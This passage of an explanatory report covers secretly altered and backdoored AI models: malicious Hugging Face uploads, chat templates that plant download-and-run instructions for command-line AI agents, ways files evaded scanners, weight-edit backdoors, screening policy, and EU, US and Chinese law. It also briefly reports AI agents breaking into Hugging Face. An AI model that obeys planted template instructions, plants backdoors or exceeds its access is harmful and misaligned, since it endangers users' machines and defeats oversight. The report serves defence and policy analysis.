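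*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones from two accounts. The two models from an account called Mir2k had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November the account replaced the models' harmless chat templates with ones that made the model start every answer with a command. A user who pasted this command into Windows would start the hidden program.

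The other account, timdedid, used only the chat template. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), when a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was aimed at AI agents that could use the computer's command line. The attacker apparently chose a very common trigger to get infections quickly, whereas a backdoor that has to stay secret for months needs a rare one.

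The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Again, there were fewer victims than downloads, because some people downloaded the Mir2k models before the templates changed, and those who came later still had to paste the command to be affected.

All of these cases involved malicious code or chat templates, not edited weights. Reports of "backdoored" models can be confusing, because security firms also use "backdoor" for a program that lets an attacker into a computer.

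### Why edited weights could go unreported

Düzgün's scan checked for suspicious templates and for extra data after the weights. The loan model with the secret phrase has neither, so it would have passed. Even if nobody had reported a backdoor in the weights of a circulating model, that would be weak evidence that none existed.

Victims of model tampering are also less likely to notice it than victims of password theft, who find out when someone uses the password. A bank may never learn why its model approved a bad loan. Youssef and colleagues point out that users who do spot a wrong answer may put it down to the model's poor performance and not suspect an edit.

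Models with backdoored weights are available on Hugging Face, since Microsoft's researchers downloaded two of them to test their scanner. Someone may have published those two openly for research. It is still unknown how many models have backdoors that their users don't know about.

A platform could estimate this by scanning a random sample of models. If its scanner caught 87.8% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did on its main test, the platform would have to scan about 34,100 models without finding a backdoor to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one public model in 10,000 has one. Even then, the scanner might have missed backdoors made by editing.

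### What existing checks miss

Platforms scan uploads for malware, but attackers can design files to get past a particular scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models stored in pickle, a format that can run code as it loads. The uploader had deliberately broken the files just after the malicious instructions. A computer loading them would have run those instructions before reaching the broken part, but Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used, hit an error and didn't flag the files. The models were apparently on the site for more than eight months. Heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that ClamAV and a scanner from Protect AI also found no problem.

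Hugging Face then improved Picklescan's handling of broken files. But ReversingLabs, the security firm that found the two models, notes that the tool relies on a list of dangerous functions, and that researchers at another firm had found unlisted functions that could run code. Antivirus software and pickle scanners also missed the five models in Düzgün's scan. Mir2k had put half a megabyte of filler after one hidden program and compressed the other, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise.

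Safer file formats work better against hidden programs because they don't depend on recognising each one. Software that loads Safetensors, an alternative to pickle, rejects any file whose tables of weights don't fill it exactly. But an uploader can still put a poisoned template or a Python script in a separate file beside the weights, and a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers that every format has to accept. Attackers can also target the service that converts models to Safetensors. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer found a way to imitate the service's bot, and that an attacker could have used this method to replace other people's models.

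A platform could apply a similar rule to GGUF and reject files with extra data at the end. Hugging Face has 226,310 GGUF repositories containing 2.56 petabytes, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. That averages about 11 gigabytes each, but the platform wouldn't have to read it all, because the chat template is near the start of the file and the same part shows where the weights should end. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, reports that Düzgün's free tool can check a model from its web address without downloading the whole file. The rule would hardly burden honest editors, because they have no reason to put a program after the weights. The platform would have to check templates again at every update, because Mir2k's templates were harmless when first uploaded.

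Verifying accounts helps against imitation. A label confirming which account belongs to OpenAI would have helped anyone who noticed that the false Privacy Filter came from "Open-OSS". Verification helps less with specialised models from little-known people, who may have no established identity to confirm. An account's age and popularity are poor substitutes. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in which 175 accounts, most of them created the previous year, hosted 3,501 malicious pages on Hugging Face. Accounts in the same campaign had given one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub.

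When these checks fail, the platform has to remove models after people have started downloading them. Düzgün's five models were downloaded another 379 times between 27 November and their removal by the 29th. Faisal found that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Attackers can also return quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes criminals who stored a malicious phone app on Hugging Face. They generated a new version roughly every 15 minutes to avoid lists of known checksums, and after one repository went offline they moved the operation and changed the icons. Someone distributing a backdoored model could avoid such lists even more easily, by changing one unimportant weight.

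An intruder could also alter models on the platform's servers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company told users that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the intruders had replaced a model, the checksum and scan results on its page would have been unreliable, and users would have needed a signature made with a key that the platform didn't hold to verify the model.

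### Should uploaders have to declare their edits?

Youssef and colleagues propose a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge". An uploader who discloses the editing methods and the facts changed would earn a badge and a prominent place in the platform's curated collections. This would reward firms that already keep good records, and a hospital could see at once that someone had edited a model's information about drug doses.

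An attacker could get the badge by lying. The person who copied OpenAI's description could have copied its declaration too, and the prominent placement would have brought more victims. A missing badge wouldn't mean much either, because many honest uploaders wouldn't bother to apply.

The badge would be more useful if it showed which claims the platform had checked and which it had only received. For example, the platform could rebuild an edited model from the signed original and the published ROME edit, and mark the edit as "reproduced" if the checksums matched. A second, undeclared edit would change the checksum, so the uploader couldn't hide it.

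A mandatory declaration would cover more models, though the platform couldn't verify most of what people wrote. It would mainly help after a problem appeared, because the platform could remove a model for a false declaration without proving that the undeclared change was malicious. To keep the burden small, the form could ask only for the base model, the kind of change and its purpose. It could accept "unknown" as an answer, since someone who merges two old models may not know everything their makers did. The form also shouldn't require people to publish private information, such as a telephone number, that an edit was meant to remove.

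### Checking where a model came from

A platform often has both the new model and the model it supposedly comes from, so it can check some claims about lineage. If an uploader names the parents of a merged model and gives the exact recipe, the platform can repeat the merge. It can also repeat compression. If the Mir2k files were meant to be compressed copies of other people's models, repeating the compression would have produced files without the hidden program.

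Fine-tuning is harder to check, for the same reasons that the clinic's training on private notes is hard to prove. A platform should label a compressed model differently when it has reproduced the compression than it labels a fine-tuned model whose weights only resemble those of its claimed base. If both carried the same "verified lineage" mark, users would trust the fine-tuned model too much.

The platform could also make compressed copies itself from signed originals. Users who only wanted a smaller file would no longer have to trust a stranger, and others could still publish their own versions. The platform would pay for the extra computing and storage, so it might offer this only for models that people often compress.

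### Which models to screen first

Checking a model's behaviour takes more work than checking a file's structure. Suppose a backdoor scan costs 50 cents in computing time. Scanning all 3.27 million repositories would cost about $1.6 million, while scanning the 10,000 most downloaded would cost $5,000. Reviewing false alarms could cost more than the scans. If one model in 100 raised a false alarm and each alarm took half an hour to review, the full scan would create over 16,000 hours of work, or about a year's work for nine people. The smaller scan would create 50 hours of work.

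But the most downloaded models may not need screening the most. The most popular model in Düzgün's scan had only 1,488 downloads. Well-known originals from large developers have also passed through fewer hands than specialised versions. A model with few downloads can still matter a great deal if a bank or hospital uses it.

A better rule would be to scan a model before the site promotes it. Anyone could still upload a model and share its address, but the model wouldn't appear in the trending list until it had passed. The false Privacy Filter reached the top within 18 hours, so a monthly scan of popular models would have come too late. Next, the site could scan models that many others build on, since those others may inherit a backdoor, and models from new accounts with names close to famous ones. Faking downloads would then get an attacker's model scanned sooner.

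### False accusations and anonymous uploaders

A warning label can ruin a small team's reputation even if the scanner is wrong. Protect AI has examined more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%, according to The Next Web (2026). Düzgün called only five models malicious, but the scans looked for different things, and a suspicious feature doesn't prove that anyone meant harm.

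How fast a platform acts should depend on the evidence. If a file contains a program that steals passwords, the platform should remove it immediately. If a scanner reports a possible trigger in the weights, the platform can stop promoting the model, send the uploader the suspected trigger, and have a person test it before publishing a warning. That delay leaves some users exposed, but it avoids accusing many honest uploaders to catch one attacker.

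Researchers also need somewhere to publish models with known backdoors, because people who build backdoor scanners need such models for testing. A site could allow these models if it clearly described the backdoor on the model's page and required users to confirm that they understood before downloading.

Requiring every uploader to prove their identity would make it harder to open hundreds of false accounts, but attackers could still steal or buy verified ones. It would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone who publishes a model that answers questions their government censors. Limiting how much a site promotes a model until it passes a scan would burden anonymous uploaders less, because they could still share their work.

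If checks become too demanding, users may move to a site that has none. The five models in Düzgün's scan were all advertised as "uncensored" or had names to that effect. If a platform banned every model that doesn't refuse requests, it would remove those five, but people who wanted such models would look elsewhere, possibly on a site that doesn't scan for hidden programs. If the aim is to stop secret alteration, the platform does better to keep such models and check whether they contain anything the uploader didn't disclose. It might separately decide to ban some of them because of what users could do with them.

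### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of late October, it expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

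NVIDIA could pay for much more screening than Hugging Face does now. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's resources can help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. NVIDIA has also committed to letting people upload and download models of their choosing, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices". Checks that only affect promotion would easily fit this commitment, but refusing uploads that lack a declaration might not.

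The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. NVIDIA has released more than 500 models on the site, more than any other contributor, so it would be screening its own models along with its competitors'. A false warning on a rival's model could benefit NVIDIA even if nobody intended it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests that rival chip makers may become less willing to rely on the site. If they moved their models elsewhere, each site would have records of fewer of the steps between a developer and a user, making it harder to trace models derived from a backdoored one. NVIDIA could reduce this risk by publishing the screening rules, applying them to its own models and letting an outside body hear appeals.

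## What does the law require of someone who edits a model?

Hugging Face can remove an altered model but, unlike a government, it can't fine the uploader or make a bank check what it installs. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A firm's duties under the Act depend mostly on what an AI system is for and, for general-purpose models, on how much computing power was used to train them. A small edit to the weights may change neither, so a person can alter a model significantly without taking on any new duty.

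### High-risk systems

The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a research centre's paper with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes two ways a system can qualify. The system can be part of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as some medical devices, or it can serve a purpose on a list covering areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, so it covers the bank's loan model.

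Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must be able to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works, if they are "unauthorised third parties". Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against data poisoning and against model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. These rules cover cases where an intruder rewrites the loan model's weights, and probably cases where a provider builds on a base model that somebody else has poisoned.

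A provider's own engineer may not count as a third party. But the same article requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, so a provider whose employee sabotaged the loan model could still be in breach.

Article 15 only requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so it sets no fixed threshold. A provider could run Microsoft's scanner, find nothing and still supply a model with a backdoor inserted by editing. A regulator or court would then have to decide whether the provider had done enough.

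### When an editor becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways for another firm to take over the provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the intended purpose of a different system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to rank loan applicants becomes a provider in the third way, without changing the model's weights. Someone who edits a false medical claim into the same chatbot does not become a provider in that way, because the edit doesn't change the chatbot's intended purpose.

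According to CERRE, the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. The modification must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or change its intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* applies this rule even if the firm already using the system doesn't pass it on. CERRE adds that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, firms don't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect.

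This definition sensibly does not depend on how many weights someone has changed. CERRE suggests that regulators look at fine-tuning, unlearning, new filters, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. It also describes cases that are hard to classify. In one, a retailer retrains its recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the retailer only lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided. That changes no code or weights but may still change the risk to applicants.

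The loan backdoor would almost certainly affect compliance, so the person who planted it would become the system's provider and owe the authorities a conformity assessment. No attacker will comply with that requirement, so the rule has more effect on honest editors. If a hospital corrects a dose in a supplier's high-risk system and the supplier never planned for such corrections, the hospital risks taking on all of the provider's duties. It may instead wait for the supplier to make the correction.

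When a firm takes over as provider, the original provider must give it technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow it targeted access for testing. The 2026 amendments to the Act spelled out these three duties, which would help anyone trying to repair a model. But the original provider can avoid them by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

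Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the AI models in it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A bank that wanted to build its loan system on a merged model from an anonymous uploader might have nobody to sign the agreement with. The requirement would keep some untraceable models out of loan decisions, but also some good models from small teams without the time or lawyers to make such agreements.

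### When the duties begin

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new high-risk dates, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives those for general-purpose models:

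| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the list, such as the bank's loan model |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products |

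According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service on these dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives the owner of an old system a reason not to change it. Correcting one fact is unlikely to count as a significant design change, but replacing a faulty model might, and a bank whose lawyers can't rule that out may prefer to keep the faulty model.

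### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and other firms can build it into their own products. The European Commission enforces the rules for these models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

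One of these further duties is to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, which the European Commission says is meant to prevent theft, misuse and widespread consequences of malfunction. For a closed model, this is the closest the Act comes to requiring the provider to stop an employee from secretly editing the weights. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt, but their providers can protect only the copies they hold. Providers of both kinds of model must also report serious incidents, which could include a harmful alteration.

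Under the Commission's guidelines, later work by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer uses ROME to correct the insurer's address, it has not made a new model, but it may have to update the model's documentation.

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after someone other than the original provider modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a downstream modifier as the new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

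A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

### How far below the threshold an edit falls

BadEdit planted a backdoor in GPT2-XL in 120 seconds. Suppose that the attacker's chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the target is a model trained with 10²⁵ operations:

- Threshold: 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
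- Edit: 120 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The edit uses about 28 million times less computing power than the threshold. The chip would have to run for about 106 years to reach it.

GPT2-XL is much smaller than a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, so editing the larger model would take more computation. The European Commission notes that the computing power needed for a given modification typically grows in proportion to the number of weights. At that rate, editing a model with a thousand times as many weights as GPT2-XL would take a thousand times as many operations, which is still only about 1/28,000 of the threshold. Two hours of ordinary fine-tuning on the same chip comes to 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/460,000 of the threshold.

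The Commission deliberately set a high threshold, which it expects few current modifications to reach. It says this lets most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether someone has given a model new abilities or trained it on a lot of new data, which matters for the Act's copyright rules. But it does little to reveal tampering, because someone who plants a backdoor wants the rest of the model to stay the same.

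A lower threshold wouldn't solve this. If the Commission set it at 10¹⁷ operations, almost every hobbyist who fine-tuned a model and released it could become a provider. An attacker could also file the same paperwork without mentioning the backdoor.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat someone as a provider after a much smaller change. The strongest case for doing so would be an edit that removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk, since it could greatly increase the risk with very little computing power. However, the Commission describes the rule more narrowly in its FAQ, where modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. Whoever inserted the loan backdoor would probably not count as a provider under either reading, because the backdoor barely changes what the model can do in general.

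A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document the modification and the data used for it. A hospital would want a similar record for any edited model, but the Act requires one only from people who have made enormous changes. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties and has to notify the Commission.

The guidelines could also affect conditional editability. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must let anyone modify the model without payment or other restrictions. A developer that sold editing keys would probably lose this exemption, and one that gave keys only to trusted firms might lose it too.

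### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover weights?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software, from baby monitors to computer programs. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main duties will apply from 11 December 2027.

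A phone app or coding assistant that contains a model is clearly software. It is less clear whether a file of weights on its own is software, because the Act defines software in terms of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. A chat template is more plausibly code, because it contains instructions that a program carries out. The Commission's July 2026 guidance covers open-source software and substantial modifications and includes 67 worked examples, but it isn't binding, and the Commission's announcement doesn't mention model weights.

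The Act may apply to altered weights through the firms that build products with them. A manufacturer must take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't make its product insecure. If a software company puts the backdoored Qwen model from ProjectDiscovery's experiment into a coding tool, and the tool leaks customers' credentials, the company is responsible for the tool's security even though someone else altered the weights. It must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting the flaw. The Act would be harder to apply to a model that gives slanted news summaries, because the slant may not make any computer less secure.

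The Act has lighter rules for open-source software. It doesn't apply to people who share free software outside any commercial activity, which would exempt many hobbyists. It also defines open-source stewards as organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software that businesses use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but they can't be fined. Hosting other people's free software doesn't in itself make a site responsible for it as a seller, so Hugging Face would not have to vouch for every upload.

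The two Acts use similar definitions of a substantial modification. According to CERRE, the criteria in draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act include whether a software update introduces new ways to attack a product or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. A hidden trigger is plainly a new way to attack a product. CERRE wants regulators to align the two definitions where they can, so that a firm covered by both Acts doesn't have to assess the same edit twice under different tests.

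### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, addresses tampering more directly than the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a model. If unauthorised modification of the weights leads to death or injury, they must report it to the state, normally within 15 days.

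These duties don't apply to most people who edit models. The law protects only unreleased weights, so the protection ends when a developer publishes them. Someone who downloads and edits a model uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so they have no duties under this law. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers of the most advanced models.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect. An employer that screened applicants with a model someone had edited to be biased could break the law without knowing about the edit. That gives employers a reason to test the model for bias, but the law doesn't apply to the person who edited the model.

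In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order doesn't itself cancel any of those laws. Older federal laws still apply to AI. For example, the ban on deceptive business practices could cover a company that sells a secretly altered model as the original.

China regulates AI services more than model files. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and make the provider responsible for what the model produces. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it. Under TC260-003, an accompanying technical document from 2024, providers should repeat their security assessment after important updates.

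Chinese providers may therefore have to change their models quickly, which is a good reason to keep them editable. But the authorities may want corrections that users would call tampering. A provider that edits a model to give the official account of a political event has the state's approval, and its users may never learn about the change. The rules offer little protection against such secret edits.

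### Crimes and compensation

Computer crime laws apply more directly to attackers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending it code, commands or information. "Damage" includes harm to the integrity of data, so an intruder who changed a model's weights on a bank's server would fit this description well. EU countries must also make it a crime to alter data on someone else's computer system without permission, and the UK and China have comparable offences.

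Insiders are a harder case because they may have permission to use the system, and American courts don't seem to have settled how the law applies to them. The prosecution would have to show that the employee had no authority to cause the damage, which would be difficult if the company had no written rule about who may edit its weights.

An intermediary who downloads an open-weight model and plants a backdoor in their own copy is an even harder case, because they haven't broken into anything and the licence probably allows changes. Any crime would have to come from what happens next. If the altered model steals passwords, prosecutors can treat it much like other malicious software. If the attacker uses the secret phrase to get a loan from the bank, that may well be fraud. But a person who uploads a model that gives slanted political summaries may have committed no crime, even if thousands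 of people believed them.

Victims can also seek compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as if they had made it. A firm that edited a medical model and sold it could therefore have to compensate a patient who received a wrong dose.

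The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a bank's losses on bad loans. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shared the altered model would not be liable under it. A company that built the model into its product could be. Victims also can't collect from an uploader nobody can identify.

Under the directive, a manufacturer may also be liable for failing to edit a model if the product became dangerous because the manufacturer didn't supply a safety update that was within its control. A developer that locks a model so that only it can make edits, then refuses to repair a defect, would have difficulty defending itself, since it would have stopped anyone else from fixing the problem.

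### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. Requiring the maker of a diagnostic program to apply for permission for each improvement would make patients wait months for better versions, but allowing any change without permission would leave the original approval meaning little. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on using them for AI.

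In a plan, the maker describes the specific changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners that produce slightly different images. The plan might let the maker retrain the program on images from those scanners if it tests the new version on 500 scans from at least five hospitals, and that version finds at least 92% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. If the new version finds only 91%, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker also can't use the plan to add tumour detection, because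 that would change what the device is for. A promise to "improve accuracy" would be too vague for the FDA to review.

The EU has a comparable rule. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, changes in a system that keeps learning after release are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. The Act's general definition of substantial modification exempts more changes, excluding any that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. CERRE observes that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to describe their future changes. A broad description lets them make more edits later without a new assessment, but gives assessors more to examine at the start.

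A plan may not cover an update's effects outside the device. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use the score to advise on anaesthesia and set off warnings on the ward. An approved update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems then receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and the ward warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed the software that produces them.

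A plan also wouldn't stop an engineer from hiding a backdoor in an approved update. But the backdoor would clearly break the rules because it wasn't among the changes listed in the plan, and that would help an investigator, and perhaps a prosecutor, after someone had found it.

### A plan for a general-purpose model

Parts of this approach would suit the developer of a general-purpose model. A plan for factual corrections could limit each edit to one fact and require much the same tests, notice and rollback as the hospital's procedure. It should also require the developer to compare every new version with the last one that had a full assessment. If the developer compared each version only with the one before, and the plan let each edit lower a test score by half a point, 20 edits could all pass and together lower the score by ten points. The plan should also cap the number of edits between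 full assessments, since edits can interfere with one another.

The stroke program has one purpose, so its maker can define a good result. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment to compare later changes with. A developer could show that an edit to an insurer's address did not change the model's scores on twenty general tests, but the bank would learn little from that about its loan decisions. The bank is better placed to write a plan for its own system, because it knows what the system is for and has past loan applications to test it on.

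Somebody also has to approve the plan and check that the developer follows it. The FDA does this for medical devices, which need its permission to go on sale. For a general-purpose model, the plan would bind only the developer. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model or someone else who compresses it never agreed to that plan, and at present no regulator would ask them for their own.

For high-risk systems in the EU, a plan could also make local repair easier. The supplier of a hospital's dosing system could include corrections by hospital staff in the plan, along with the tests required and who must approve them. A correction that followed the plan should not count as a substantial modification, because the supplier would have foreseen it in the original assessment. The hospital could then fix a wrong dose the same day without becoming the system's legal provider.

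## Should access to weights or editing tools be restricted?

A hospital can correct its own model only if it has the weights and a tool for changing them. Governments and developers could restrict access to either, and in July 2026 whether to do so became a political question in Washington. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American research.

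The debate that followed was mostly about people who use a model's abilities to do harm. Secret alteration by an intermediary hardly came up, although any restriction would affect that too. The main options, roughly from least to most restrictive, are these:

| Option | Tampering it prevents | Legitimate edits it ends | Once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with monitoring | None directly, but platforms can find and remove altered copies | None | Private copies remain |
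| Release in tiers, by assessed risk | Removal of safeguards from the most dangerous models, unless the weights leak | Edits to those models by people who don't qualify for access | A developer can open a restricted model later but can't restrict an open one |
| Editing only through a provider | Most alteration by outsiders | Any edit the provider doesn't offer | The provider can withdraw a bad edit from every customer |
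| Limits on publishing editing tools | Some attempts by people with little skill | Edits by firms that rely on free tools | Downloaded tools keep working |
| No release of weights and no editing service | Alteration by outsiders, unless the weights leak | All edits by anyone but the developer | Earlier releases stay in use |

### The case for open weights

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later. The August version, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Google, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Some signatories profit from open models, for example by selling the chips needed to run them, but Google and OpenAI also sell closed models.

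The companies argue that open weights increase competition and let organisations adapt models, control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they say closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

That last point is a good argument about secret alteration. Someone who has the weights can compare checksums, run a backdoor scanner or rebuild a published edit, but a customer of a closed model can't do any of this. The companies also expect a broad community to find and fix weaknesses in open models. This is less reassuring for a bank that installs a little-known merged model, because most of that community will have examined the famous originals instead.

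The companies can point to Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in as a practical example, since closed models blocked its requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis took hours instead of days and sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Because the attack came from OpenAI's own models, a ban on open weights would not have prevented it and might have slowed the response.

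This is better evidence for letting firms run models themselves than for letting firms edit those models, because Hugging Face doesn't mention changing GLM-5.2. Providers could also solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators a hosted model with fewer refusals. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### What Anthropic's chief executive asked for

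Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open weights.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. That risk is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this second risk worse, because it is hard to apply guardrails or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open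 models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

He proposes tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He also wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part.

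Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence could take years. He wants tests to settle the question for each model. The companies want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which could mean waiting until somebody has been hurt. Tech Policy Press takes a position close to Amodei's. It calls a ban a terrible idea but says open models shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

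### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, sets out a more detailed system. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, after an application process similar to the one for UK Biobank health data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without getting its weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would keep the model to itself. Existing models would not have to be withdrawn.

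Restricting downloads works only if every recipient keeps the weights secure. If 500 research groups hold the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. After a leak, the model is effectively open to everyone except people who follow the rules.

Developers would also need a common standard. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk directly, but one developer's caution does little good if another releases an equivalent model. To bring American developers into a common standard, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*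 suggests protecting them from antitrust law, so that they could cooperate on security, if they agreed to release capable open models on a schedule after independent risk evaluations.

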